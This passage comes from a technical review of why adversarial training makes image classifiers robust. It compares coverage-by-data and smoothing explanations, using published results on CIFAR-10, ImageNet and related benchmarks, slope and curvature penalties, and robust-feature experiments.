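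So a robust learner can't use many of the cues that make CIFAR-10 easy, and the remaining ones take more examples to learn. This resembles a much milder form of the paper's artificial cube problem. It could also explain why robust learning needs more data, without any role for empty space around the training images.

### Noise points and a slope penalty

Paknezhad and colleagues tested the coverage explanation more directly. Their data sparsity hypothesis is that most of the input space contains no natural data, and that a large network has enough spare parameters to fit many different boundaries there. These boundaries can be equally accurate on natural images but lie at very different distances from them.

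The test compares three sets of networks, all trained with a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every output with respect to every input value. The first set had the penalty only at the training images. The second had it at the training images and at unlabelled noisy copies of them. The third combined the penalty with noise added inside the network, after its last convolutional layer. Robustness is the average size of the smallest change that an attack called DeepFool needed to alter the network's answer, as a fraction of the size of the image. Imagenette is a set of larger photographs in ten classes.

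| Dataset | Penalty at training images | Penalty at noisy copies too | Penalty with noise inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.61 | 10.83 | 15.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0356 | 0.0398 | 0.0442 |
| Imagenette | 0.0257 | 0.0273 | 0.0421 |

The noisy copies increased the distance to the boundary by 12% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on Imagenette, and clean accuracy barely changed. The MNIST figures are too large to be real distances to the boundary. Changing a digit into one of another class takes a change at most two or three times the size of the image, and these networks classified almost 99% of digits correctly, so a boundary must usually lie within that distance. DeepFool must have missed these much closer boundaries, perhaps because the penalty had flattened the slopes it follows.

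The comparison also doesn't hold smoothness fixed. The noisy copies had no labels, so they only added places where the penalty applied. Networks trained with them were probably smoother over a wider area, but Paknezhad and colleagues didn't report the slopes. The result shows that penalising slopes in more places helps somewhat, which the smoothing explanation also predicts.

Two of their other results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the benefit comes from covering a wide area. Adding noise inside the network gave larger distances than training on noisy copies on all three datasets, although it adds no new points to the input space. They also varied the spread of the noisy copies by a factor of 30, using a version of the slope penalty that takes less compute. DeepFool distances changed moderately, but accuracy against the fast gradient sign method and PGD stayed about the same.

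Replacing the noisy copies with real photographs raised robust accuracy only slightly. These networks had few labelled images and only one extra point for each, but real photographs seem to help little more than noise when used only as places to measure a slope.

### Real images with guessed labels

Extra photographs are worth much more when they come with labels, even guessed ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Their method has three steps:

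1. Train a standard network on the 50,000 labelled images.
2. Let this network guess a label for each of the 500,000 new images.
3. Train a second network adversarially on all 550,000.

The standard network only labels unaltered images, so its lack of robustness doesn't matter. With the extra images, robust accuracy was 62.5% and clean accuracy was 89.7%, compared with 55.4% and 84.9% for the same kind of adversarial training without them. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) describes a similar method that gave comparable results with images from the same collection.

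Extra images helped almost as much with guessed labels as with true ones. SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones with known labels. Carmon and colleagues got 75.3% robust accuracy from the core set alone, 86.0% after adding the extra images with guessed labels, and 86.4% with the true labels.

The loss they used has one term for the correct label at the unaltered image and another that penalises any difference between the predictions at the image and at the worst nearby point. Each new image therefore adds both a labelled point and a new place to enforce smoothness. They also compared their method with virtual adversarial training, which uses unlabelled images only to keep predictions stable around them. Virtual adversarial training improved little on adversarial training without extra images, and using guessed labels gave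 3 to 6 points more. This is some of the better evidence that labelled points do something that smoothing at the same images doesn't, but the two methods differ in other details, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The new images have to resemble the old ones. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), going from 200,000 to 500,000 extra images added 1.83 points of robust accuracy. According to the paper, images further down the ranking are less likely to belong to any CIFAR-10 class. Carmon and colleagues still saw a gain when half of their extra images were random. But blanking out patches of the existing images or applying automatically chosen distortions to them, two popular techniques, gave essentially no benefit in adversarial training without extra images. This suggests that extra natural images help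 by closing sampling gaps rather than by filling empty space.

### Generated images and the current record

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used one to produce additional training images without any outside dataset. Their network reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 4.58 points above the previous best and also better than earlier results that used outside images. This is a little puzzling for the coverage explanation, since a generator trained on CIFAR-10 has no information about photographs beyond what is in CIFAR-10. But it can produce plausible images between and around its training images, which a classifier may not find by itself.

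Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used far more data, with 300 million different generated images. Their best network reached 73.71% accuracy against Croce and Hein's four-attack ensemble and 93.68% on clean images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still listed it first on RobustBench's public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses this ensemble. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports further gains for leading networks from a change made after training, with no new data, so 73.71% may not be the highest accuracy achieved.

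Data can't be credited with the whole rise from the 44% that Croce and Hein measured for the network of Mądry and colleagues, because the newer networks are also much larger, use a different loss and average their weights during training. A fairer comparison holds training compute equal. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images and reached 71.59%, while the 267-million-parameter network of Wang and colleagues had reached 70.69%. At that level of compute, more images helped more than more parameters did, although slightly better images may have contributed.

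From hundreds of training runs they fitted a formula for the loss, which mixes the losses on clean and attacked images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The second term is the part of the loss that more images can remove. E is the part that remains however large N and D become, and it is higher for generators whose images look less like real ones.

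The best way to use extra compute also depends on the quality of the generated images. With the worst generator tested, the best use of ten times the compute was a network 5.4 times as large and only 1.9 times as many images. With one of the best generators, it was a network 3.6 times as large and 2.7 times as many images. Labelled points therefore help less when they are further from the distribution of natural images, as we would expect if the useful ones fill rare regions and sampling gaps.

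Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%. Some of the altered images may have no right answer. Three members of the research team looked at the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network, and GPT-4 classified them as well. By their criteria, 727 no longer showed the labelled object clearly, and some clearly showed something else. Three colleagues are a small sample, but the result casts doubt on the assumption, shared by both explanations, that the label stays correct throughout the perturbation ball. If people could classify all the other altered test images, their average accuracy would be 90.46%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

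*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images gives consistent gains beyond those from adding generated images to the training data.

### Robust overfitting

Robust overfitting is the gap between a network's robustness on its training images and its robustness on new ones. The decline in robust test accuracy late in long PGD runs is one sign of it. Ordinary overfitting is usually mild in image networks, so the size of this gap surprised researchers. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 that resisted PGD on almost all training images but on only 47% of test images, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. The gap was small on MNIST.

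Adversarial training generates new images in every epoch, but they are all altered versions of the same 50,000 photographs. A large enough network can learn each photograph together with its perturbation ball, including unusual ones such as the plate that looks like an apple. After that, it learns little about other photographs from further epochs. The Lipschitz-1 networks overfitted in the same way, so limiting the slope doesn't prevent this overfitting.

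Training on new images reduces memorization. Two hundred epochs on CIFAR-10 and one pass through 10 million generated images produce the same number of altered images, but in the second case each one comes from a different original. Bartoldson and colleagues used this second approach to train most of the networks they fit their formula to, so those networks had almost no chance to memorize. One of their networks was trained without any real CIFAR-10 images and still reached 71.7% robust accuracy on the real test set.

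Both explanations have to account for why networks are less robust on test images than on training images. The reason could be that test images lie in sampling gaps, which would fit the coverage explanation. Under the smoothing explanation, the network would have to be less smooth around test images. That may be true of ordinary networks, but it can't be the reason in Lipschitz-1 networks.

### The same images under standard training

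If a shortage of data caused adversarial examples, extra data should reduce them under standard training too. Carmon and colleagues trained a standard network on the same 550,000 images, with the same guessed labels. Its clean accuracy was 96.4%, the highest in their comparison, and its robust accuracy was 0%. Adversarial training on a tenth as many images gave a robust accuracy of 55.4%.

This is a serious problem for the simplest version of the coverage explanation, which predicts that extra data can replace some of the adversarial training. A more careful version avoids this problem by distinguishing two kinds of gap. More natural images fill the gaps left by sampling, but adversarial examples may lie outside the natural image distribution's support, so the network would still need adversarial training to cover them.

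The principal-component results suggest a different reason. A standard network can get most of its accuracy from directions in which images barely vary, and these cues are just as reliable in new photographs as in old ones, so more data does not push the network to stop using them. The learner in the Gaussian problem became robust from extra unaltered examples alone, but it could only average its examples and had no such cues to use.

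Lipschitz-1 networks also become robust without adversarial points, and they improve steadily with data. In the successful cases, adversarial training, a limit on slope or a very simple learning rule stops the network from relying on small differences. The amount of data then determines how often the restricted network is right about a new image. Ten times as many photographs is a modest increase, and the zero doesn't prove that standard training would fail at every scale. But if robustness required a training image close to every test image, CIFAR-10 would need an estimated total of at least 10³¹ images.

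## Does smoothing without new training points give robustness?

Smoothing penalties give much of the robustness of adversarial training, and some have matched it. But most of the successful penalties still evaluate the model at altered inputs, which makes them hard to distinguish from adversarial training. Smoothness also isn't enough by itself, because one network can have twice the robust accuracy of another with about the same local Lipschitz constant.

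### Penalising the slope at the training images

The simplest penalty is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L(\theta,x_i,y_i)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\|\Big]$$

λ sets the strength of the penalty, and versions differ in the norm they use and whether they square it. For small ε, this objective is nearly the adversarial one, as the first-order expansion showed. Training with it is also the cleanest test of the smoothing explanation, because it evaluates the model only at the original images.

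In early results, smoothing with a gradient penalty gave some robustness, but less than adversarial training. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* reports 21.3% robust accuracy for a gradient penalty, 43.5% for adversarial training and 0% for standard training on CIFAR-10, against ten steps of PGD with ε = 0.031 (about 8/255). On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photograph collection, the comparison used a much smaller ε, and the gradient penalty reached 62.1% and adversarial training 82.3%.

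*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a far better result on ImageNet. A gradient penalty at unaltered images gave more than 90% of state-of-the-art robustness with 63% of the computation. This is some of the strongest evidence for the smoothing explanation, since the network trained on no points inside the perturbation balls except their centres.

The result depends critically on the smoothness of the activation function, the simple function that each unit in a network applies to its input. The usual choice, ReLU, consists of two straight lines that meet in a kink at zero. A ReLU network is therefore linear in pieces, and its slope can change abruptly where two pieces meet. With a smooth activation, the slope at an image is probably a better guide to how the network behaves in the rest of the ball.

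*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) found that low-curvature activation functions also largely mitigate robust overfitting. Capping the slope doesn't do this, as the Lipschitz-1 networks showed, so the two kinds of smoothness may affect generalisation differently.

### Penalising curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, first measured how training on adversarial examples changes a network that has already had standard training. After 20 more epochs on adversarial examples from CIFAR-10, the curvature of the loss around test images had dropped sharply, and simple attacks had become almost as effective as elaborate ones. At ε = 4/255, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% against a single-step attack and 0.2% against 20 steps of PGD. The retrained network's accuracy was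 61.0% and 56.9%, respectively.

They then worked out how curvature affects the margin, assuming that the loss is quadratic near an image. Let c be the amount by which the loss can rise before the answer changes, g the length of the gradient, and ν the largest curvature in any direction. The smallest Euclidean change that fools the classifier is then at least

$$\frac{g}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right)$$

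With g = c = 1, this distance is close to 1 when ν is near zero, 0.5 when ν = 4, and 0.2 when ν = 40. The bound is exact if the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature. On CIFAR-10, the two directions were fairly close after the adversarial training, with an average cosine of 0.90.

This is consistent with the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Their argument also requires a steep slope, and a loss can be nearly linear with a shallow slope.

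Lower curvature could still be a side effect of adversarial training and not the reason it works. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, with a method called CURE that adds the term

$$\|\nabla L(x+hz)-\nabla L(x)\|^2$$

The vector z has length 1 and points in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and h is a short step. The penalty is large if the gradient changes a lot over that step. Twenty epochs of training with this penalty raised a network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 36.3%, and a larger network reached 41.4%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%, respectively.

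The larger CURE network still scored 41.1% against 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% against an attack that uses no gradients, so the penalty doesn't seem to work merely by hiding the gradients. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that reduced curvature drives the success of adversarial training. They suggested that the remaining shortfall might come from effects that a quadratic approximation misses or from a poor choice of settings.

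### Penalising departures from a straight line

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest error that a straight-line prediction of the loss makes anywhere in the perturbation ball:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\left|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)\right|$$

The quantity γ captures cases where the loss is flat at a training point but rises nearby, which a gradient penalty can miss. In the logistic example with weights ten times as large, the slope at the training point accounted for almost none of the rise in loss under attack, and γ includes all of the rise that the slope left out.

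From the definition, the loss at every point in the ball satisfies

$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+|\delta\cdot\nabla_x L(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x)$$

Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), minimises a weighted sum of the three terms on the right. It needs an inner search for the point where the straight-line prediction is worst, but that search takes fewer steps than PGD training usually does.

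A linearity penalty also limits steep slopes, because γ is computed from the loss rather than the classifier's score. The score can change steeply in a straight line, but cross-entropy loss curves when the score changes enough to alter the predicted probabilities. If p is the predicted probability of the correct label, then |δ · ∇L| is at most about √(2γ/p), so a small γ forces a gentle slope unless the model gives the correct label a very low probability.

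The experiments support this. LLR reached 44.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a two-step search and no separate slope term. Adversarial training with one or two PGD steps scored 0% against the same attack and needed four steps to reach about 46%. Its loss also became much more linear somewhere between two and four steps.

Qin and colleagues retrained several methods with the same network and a smooth activation function. One was TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Its two-part loss is like the one Carmon and colleagues used and needs correct labels only for the unaltered images. The strongest attack tries every wrong label in turn.

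| Method | Clean accuracy | Weak attack | Strong attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 54.0% | 48.8% |
| TRADES | 87.4% | 51.6% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| CURE | 84.3% | 48.6% | 47.3% | 45.4% |
| LLR | 86.8% | 54.2% | 53.0% | 51.1% |

Adversarial training lost eight points between the weakest and strongest attacks, while LLR and CURE each lost about three. The penalties therefore withstood stronger attacks at least as well as adversarial training did. These tests predate Croce and Hein's attack ensemble, so the figures may still be a little high.

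On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, LLR reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. The accuracy comparison used only 1,000 test images. At ε = 16/255, both methods had close to 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy.

### Penalties that still visit altered inputs

LLR is closer to adversarial training than its name suggests. It evaluates the loss, with the correct label, at the worst point its search finds, so a supporter of the coverage explanation could reasonably count these points as added training points. If all three terms in its objective have weight 1, LLR also minimises an upper bound on the loss that adversarial training minimises.

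CURE is further from training on new points because it requires only a similar gradient at the shifted point, not a low loss, although it uses the correct label to compute that gradient. TRADES uses no correct labels at altered points, yet it did slightly better than adversarial training against the strongest attack. However, its penalty in effect copies the model's own answer from the image to the points around it, much like the labeller Goodfellow and colleagues describe, which copies from nearby points.

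A network can become robust without correct labels for altered inputs, but most of these methods still measure how it behaves on those inputs. The gradient penalty does not, so its success on ImageNet matters more to the dispute than LLR's higher scores on CIFAR-10.

### Room for a smooth classifier

Smoothing could give only limited robustness if images of different classes were very close together, because the output would have to change quickly between them. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value.

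| Dataset | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| SVHN | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Perturbation balls around two images can't overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart, and every distance in the table is greater than 2ε. These distances exclude a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images in SVHN and Restricted ImageNet.

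The paper then proves that a smooth classifier exists. For each class, this classifier computes the distance from the input to the closest possible image of that class and divides it by r, then chooses the class with the smallest result. At a natural image, the result is 0 for the correct class and at least 2 for every other class. Moving the input by r changes each result by at most 1, so no other class can have a smaller result than the correct one.

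However, nobody has every possible image of a class. With only the training images, this rule becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier, which could need an enormous number of images to be robust on photographs. Still, the fact that the classes are separated weakens the claim that robustness and accuracy must conflict on these datasets.

### Similar slopes, different robustness

The same paper measured how smooth trained networks are by estimating the local Lipschitz constant around each test image with a search similar to PGD, then averaging the estimates over the test set. The results for CIFAR-10 are below. The last column is the difference between robust accuracy on training and test images, in percentage points.

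| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Local Lipschitz constant | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 0.0 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 29 | 3.9 |
| LLR | 91.4% | 22.1% | 95 | 4.5 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26 | 49.9 |
| TRADES, light penalty | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28 | 44.6 |
| TRADES, heavy penalty | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13 | 42.7 |

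The paper concludes that smoother networks are mostly more robust, which is a fair reading of the table as a whole. But adversarial training had twice the robust accuracy of the gradient penalty, even though their Lipschitz constants were nearly equal. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with a light penalty was less smooth than the gradient penalty but more robust, with a Lipschitz constant of 2,145 versus 887 and a robust accuracy of 79.9% versus 62.1%.

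The margin inequality suggests why, since robustness depends on the gap between the class scores divided by the slope, and a slope penalty can shrink the gap as well as the slope. Adversarial training also raises the correct label's score throughout the ball. The network with a gradient penalty was robust on only about 25% of its training images, compared with 93% for the adversarially trained network. This supports a moderate version of the coverage explanation, in which requiring the right answer at the altered points adds robustness beyond what flatness provides.

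The comparison may underrate the penalties, because none of the methods were tuned for best performance. LLR scored 22.1% here but up to 52.8% in Qin and colleagues' experiments, which used a stronger attack. Better settings might close much of the gap.

In linear classifiers, limiting the slope leads to larger margins and better generalisation, but the smoothest of these networks had some of the largest gaps in accuracy between training and test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the gap. With the heavy TRADES penalty, it cut the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, lowered the Lipschitz constant from 13 to 8 and raised robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. With ordinary adversarial training, it cut the gap from 49.9 to 44.1 points, but the Lipschitz constant rose and robust accuracy stayed about the same, so better generalisation doesn't always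 come with greater smoothness.

### Less confident answers and thicker boundaries

In *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks*, Wen, Li and Jia (2020) studied the drawbacks of smoothing. They adversarially trained networks with increasing ε and measured how strongly each layer stretches different directions of its input. As ε grew, the stretching became more even across directions in most layers, the networks responded less abruptly to small changes, and robust accuracy rose.

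The gaps between class scores shrank too. More and more test images ended up with nearly tied scores, some with a wrong class slightly ahead, and clean accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, the test loss fell even though the error rate rose, because the wrong predictions had become less confident.

When Wen and colleagues describe this as examples crowding around the decision boundary, they mean closeness in score. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the boundary was further away in input space after training on adversarial examples. Both can be true if the slope falls by more than the score gap does. Wen and colleagues conjecture that a network can't smooth away the effect of adversarial changes without also smoothing away some of the differences between classes. That would explain part of the loss in clean accuracy without appealing to gaps in the data.

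Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), proposed a measure that combines distance and confidence. They draw a line from an image to an adversarial example and measure the length of the part where one class's predicted probability minus the other's is between two fixed values, usually 0 and 0.75. With those values, the thickness for a linear logistic classifier with weights w is 1.95/‖w‖. Multiplying the weights by ten makes the boundary ten times thinner without moving it, so thickness depends more on how steeply the predicted probabilities change than on the margin.

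They adversarially trained many networks on CIFAR-10, varying settings such as weight decay, learning rate and stopping time. Networks with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy on test images and smaller robust generalisation gaps. Margin, which they could only approximate along the direction of an attack, didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

Thickening the boundary without adversarial examples improved robustness much less. Yang and colleagues compared mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, with a version that sometimes blends an image with pure noise labelled "none". The noisy version thickened the boundary, but accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255 rose only from 2.0% to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 0% to 1.5% on CIFAR-100. Thickness may be a good indicator of robustness among networks that are already adversarially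 trained, even if increasing it does little to make a network robust.

### Smoothness and the size of the network

A network may also be too small to fit its training data smoothly. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved that for many data distributions, a model needs at least about nd parameters to fit n points with noisy labels in d dimensions while keeping its Lipschitz constant around 1. Without the smoothness requirement, about n parameters are enough.

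The proof is a counting argument. When the number of dimensions d is large, a function with Lipschitz constant L is almost constant over most of the data, so the chance that any one such function matches the noise in all n labels is only about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions. For one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², so L must be at least about √(nd/p).

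For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, or 1.4 million if only the estimated 28 dimensions of variation count, so the law is hard to apply precisely to photographs. The law does agree with the finding of Mądry and colleagues that small networks fail at adversarial training.

The law concerns the slope needed to fit the training set, and Bubeck and Sellke left its connection to robustness on new inputs as an open problem. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, connect the two for squared error. Let σ² be the error that noise makes unavoidable, R the model's error on clean training inputs, and ρ the size of the attack. The robust error on new inputs then exceeds the robust error on training inputs by at least

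$$\sigma^2-\left(\sqrt{R}+L\rho\right)^2$$

A smooth model that has fitted the noise has a low training error even under attack, but no model can have an error below σ² on new inputs. If σ² = 0.25, R = 0 and Lρ = 0.2, the gap between the two errors is at least 0.21. A smooth model can therefore look very robust on its training set but do badly on new data, much as the Lipschitz-1 networks did.

More and colleagues combine this with a limit on how large the gap can be for functions of a given smoothness. They find that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), the same rate as in an earlier law for arbitrary data distributions. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this barely constrains image classifiers. A finer version, for functions that already have a small robust error, also depends on ρ. Neither version includes the number of parameters, so the link between model size and robust generalisation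 remains open.

### A penalty that depends on data density

All the penalties so far ignore where natural data are common or rare. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, use an estimate of the data density p to decide which changes in the model to penalise. Their penalty is the average over the data of

$$\left(\Delta f(x)+\nabla\log p(x)\cdot\nabla f(x)\right)^2$$

where f is a score for the model's answer and ∇ log p points towards more typical inputs. If the data follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, this average equals an ordinary squared-slope penalty plus a curvature penalty. If the data lie close to a thin surface, the penalty falls most heavily on slopes that lead off the surface, where adversarial changes may go. It is a smoothing method that borrows a central idea from the coverage explanation.

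Adding the penalty to standard training on CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy against Croce and Hein's ensemble from 0% to 10.6% but lowered clean accuracy from 77.9% to 70.9%. In most of their adversarial experiments, Kozyra and Reinert added the penalty to adversarial training instead. They trained those networks without the usual data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. When they restored augmentation in TRADES training, the penalty's benefit disappeared and then reversed.

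| Augmentation | Robust accuracy without TASER | Robust accuracy with TASER | Clean accuracy without TASER | Clean accuracy with TASER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 29.4% | 67.2% | 65.9% |
| Flips | 28.7% | 30.0% | 72.3% | 65.4% |
| Flips and crops | 34.4% | 25.7% | 74.1% | 61.9% |

The penalty raised robust accuracy by 7.4 points without augmentation but lowered it by 8.7 points with flips and crops. Flips and crops alone raised it by 12.4 points, more than the penalty did. This slightly favours the coverage explanation, since flipped and cropped photographs are plausible new images with correct labels.

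Kozyra and Reinert suggest that the density estimate did not match the augmented training images. They took the estimate from a fixed, pretrained diffusion model and evaluated it at those images, so the penalty may have acted on slopes in the wrong directions. This explanation is plausible for crops, which shift the picture and leave a padded border. It is less convincing for flips, because a mirrored photograph is about as typical as the original. Yet flips alone removed most of the gain in robustness.

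The penalty may have been too strong. Without augmentation, the network can easily memorise its 50,000 images, so almost any regularisation might help. Augmentation already regularises the network, so adding a penalty of the same strength could make it underfit, and the 12-point fall in clean accuracy looks like underfitting. Kozyra and Reinert acknowledge that their experiment can't separate a mismatch from the effects of optimisation or penalty strength.

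Another of their experiments gives the mismatch explanation some support. They trained a different CIFAR-10 network on flipped and cropped images but computed the penalty at the original images, with a density model fitted to augmented ones. The penalty raised clean accuracy from 89.3% to 92.2%, and accuracy on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur from 73.4% to 81.8%. But this experiment used no adversarial training, and they had chosen the penalty's strength on validation data, so the result fits equally well with the explanation that the penalty was too strong in the other experiment.

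## Could adversarial training work by changing what the model relies on?

Adversarial training changes which patterns a network relies on. Standard training on images without the fragile patterns also gives modest robustness, but much of it disappears under stronger attacks or larger alterations. Most theories about what a network relies on describe how smoothing works or which gaps in the data matter, so they don't replace the two main explanations.

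### Images rebuilt from a robust network

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an adversary picks the worst alteration of each image:

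$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. The low-variance directions that predict the label in CIFAR-10 are probably examples. Standard training rewards only usefulness, so a network will use both robust and non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues argued that adversarial training works by stopping the network from using the non-robust ones.

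If so, removing non-robust features from the training images should make standard training produce a robust network. They tried this on CIFAR-10:

1. Train a network adversarially, and let g(x) be its activations in the last layer before the output.
2. For each training image x, take another training image at random and alter it by gradient descent until its activations are close to g(x).
3. Give the altered image the label of x.
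4. Train a new network on the 50,000 rebuilt images, using standard training.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting image. The starting image is unrelated to the label, so such a pattern should be useless for predicting the label. The results are below, with ε measured as Euclidean distance.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
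|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, rebuilt images started from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A pure coverage account has trouble explaining this result, because the rebuilt dataset has no more images than the original and the new network never trains on adversarial examples made against it. A supporter could argue that the rebuilt images are labelled points in off-support regions, but so are the images in the last row, which are just as numerous and gave no robustness. Those images did stay closer to their starting photographs, though, so the two sets don't occupy the same places. The smoothing explanation accounts for the result more easily, because training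 does little to make a network react steeply to fine patterns that don't predict the label.

Another of their experiments is even harder to reconcile with the coverage explanation. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network gave it a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. To a person, nearly every image looked mislabelled. The new network nevertheless classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the wrong labels were random, and 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, so that relying on the visible content would give the wrong answer. If a network's errors on adversarial examples were arbitrary guesses in regions without training data, another network would learn nothing about real photographs from them. Gradient masking can't explain the result either, because the result concerns accuracy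 on unaltered images.

Some adversarial examples do seem arbitrary. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with alterations chosen to fool one network but not others trained the same way. Networks trained on these images scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, about what guessing would give.

### Stronger attacks on the rebuilt images

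Ilyas and colleagues attacked their networks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, used Croce and Hein's attack ensemble instead. They used a network that was robust at ε = 8/255 per colour value to rebuild CIFAR-10, then trained four kinds of network on the rebuilt dataset. A small convolutional network had 52.9% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD but 0.0% against the ensemble, and none of the other three kept more than 0.4%. On the images Ilyas and colleagues published, the best of the four kept 6.9% accuracy at a Euclidean ε of about 0.5.

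The cause was overconfidence, which left PGD without a useful gradient around correctly classified images. Tsilivis and colleagues had the same problem with their own method, which optimises the training images directly so that a simple model fitted to them resists attack. A small network trained on those images scored 67.0% against PGD and 0.0% against the ensemble, compared with 31.5% and 26.2% for adversarial training.

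That would refute the original claim if it held for all networks, but Tsilivis and colleagues trained theirs without data augmentation. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested how much this matters. Against the ensemble at a Euclidean ε of 0.5, a network trained on rebuilt images without augmentation kept 8.2% accuracy. Flips and crops raised this to 19.5%, and random colour changes to 20.8%. This is close to the 21.9% that Ilyas and colleagues first reported, although the networks differ. I think the effect is real but small, at less than a third of what adversarial training achieves.

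This robustness also fades quickly as the alterations grow. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the network trained on rebuilt images scored 42.2% at ε = 3/255 per colour value, about half the adversarially trained network's 83.2%. At 8/255, it scored 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

Crawford and colleagues attribute the difference to the return of non-robust features. They checked whether each successful attack also changed the outputs of four other networks trained in the same way. If it did, the attack had probably altered a pattern that all the networks use, rather than just exploiting a flaw in one of them. At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on rebuilt images noticeably changed the other networks' outputs. When they rebuilt the images again from this network's activations, the results looked like their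 starting images, as they do with a standard network.

A network can build a robust pattern from many fragile ones, much as it might detect an outline from faint local edges. The training images determine which patterns predict the label, but not how the network computes them. So adversarial training must do more than select robust information. It may also fill gaps in the training data or smooth the decision boundary.

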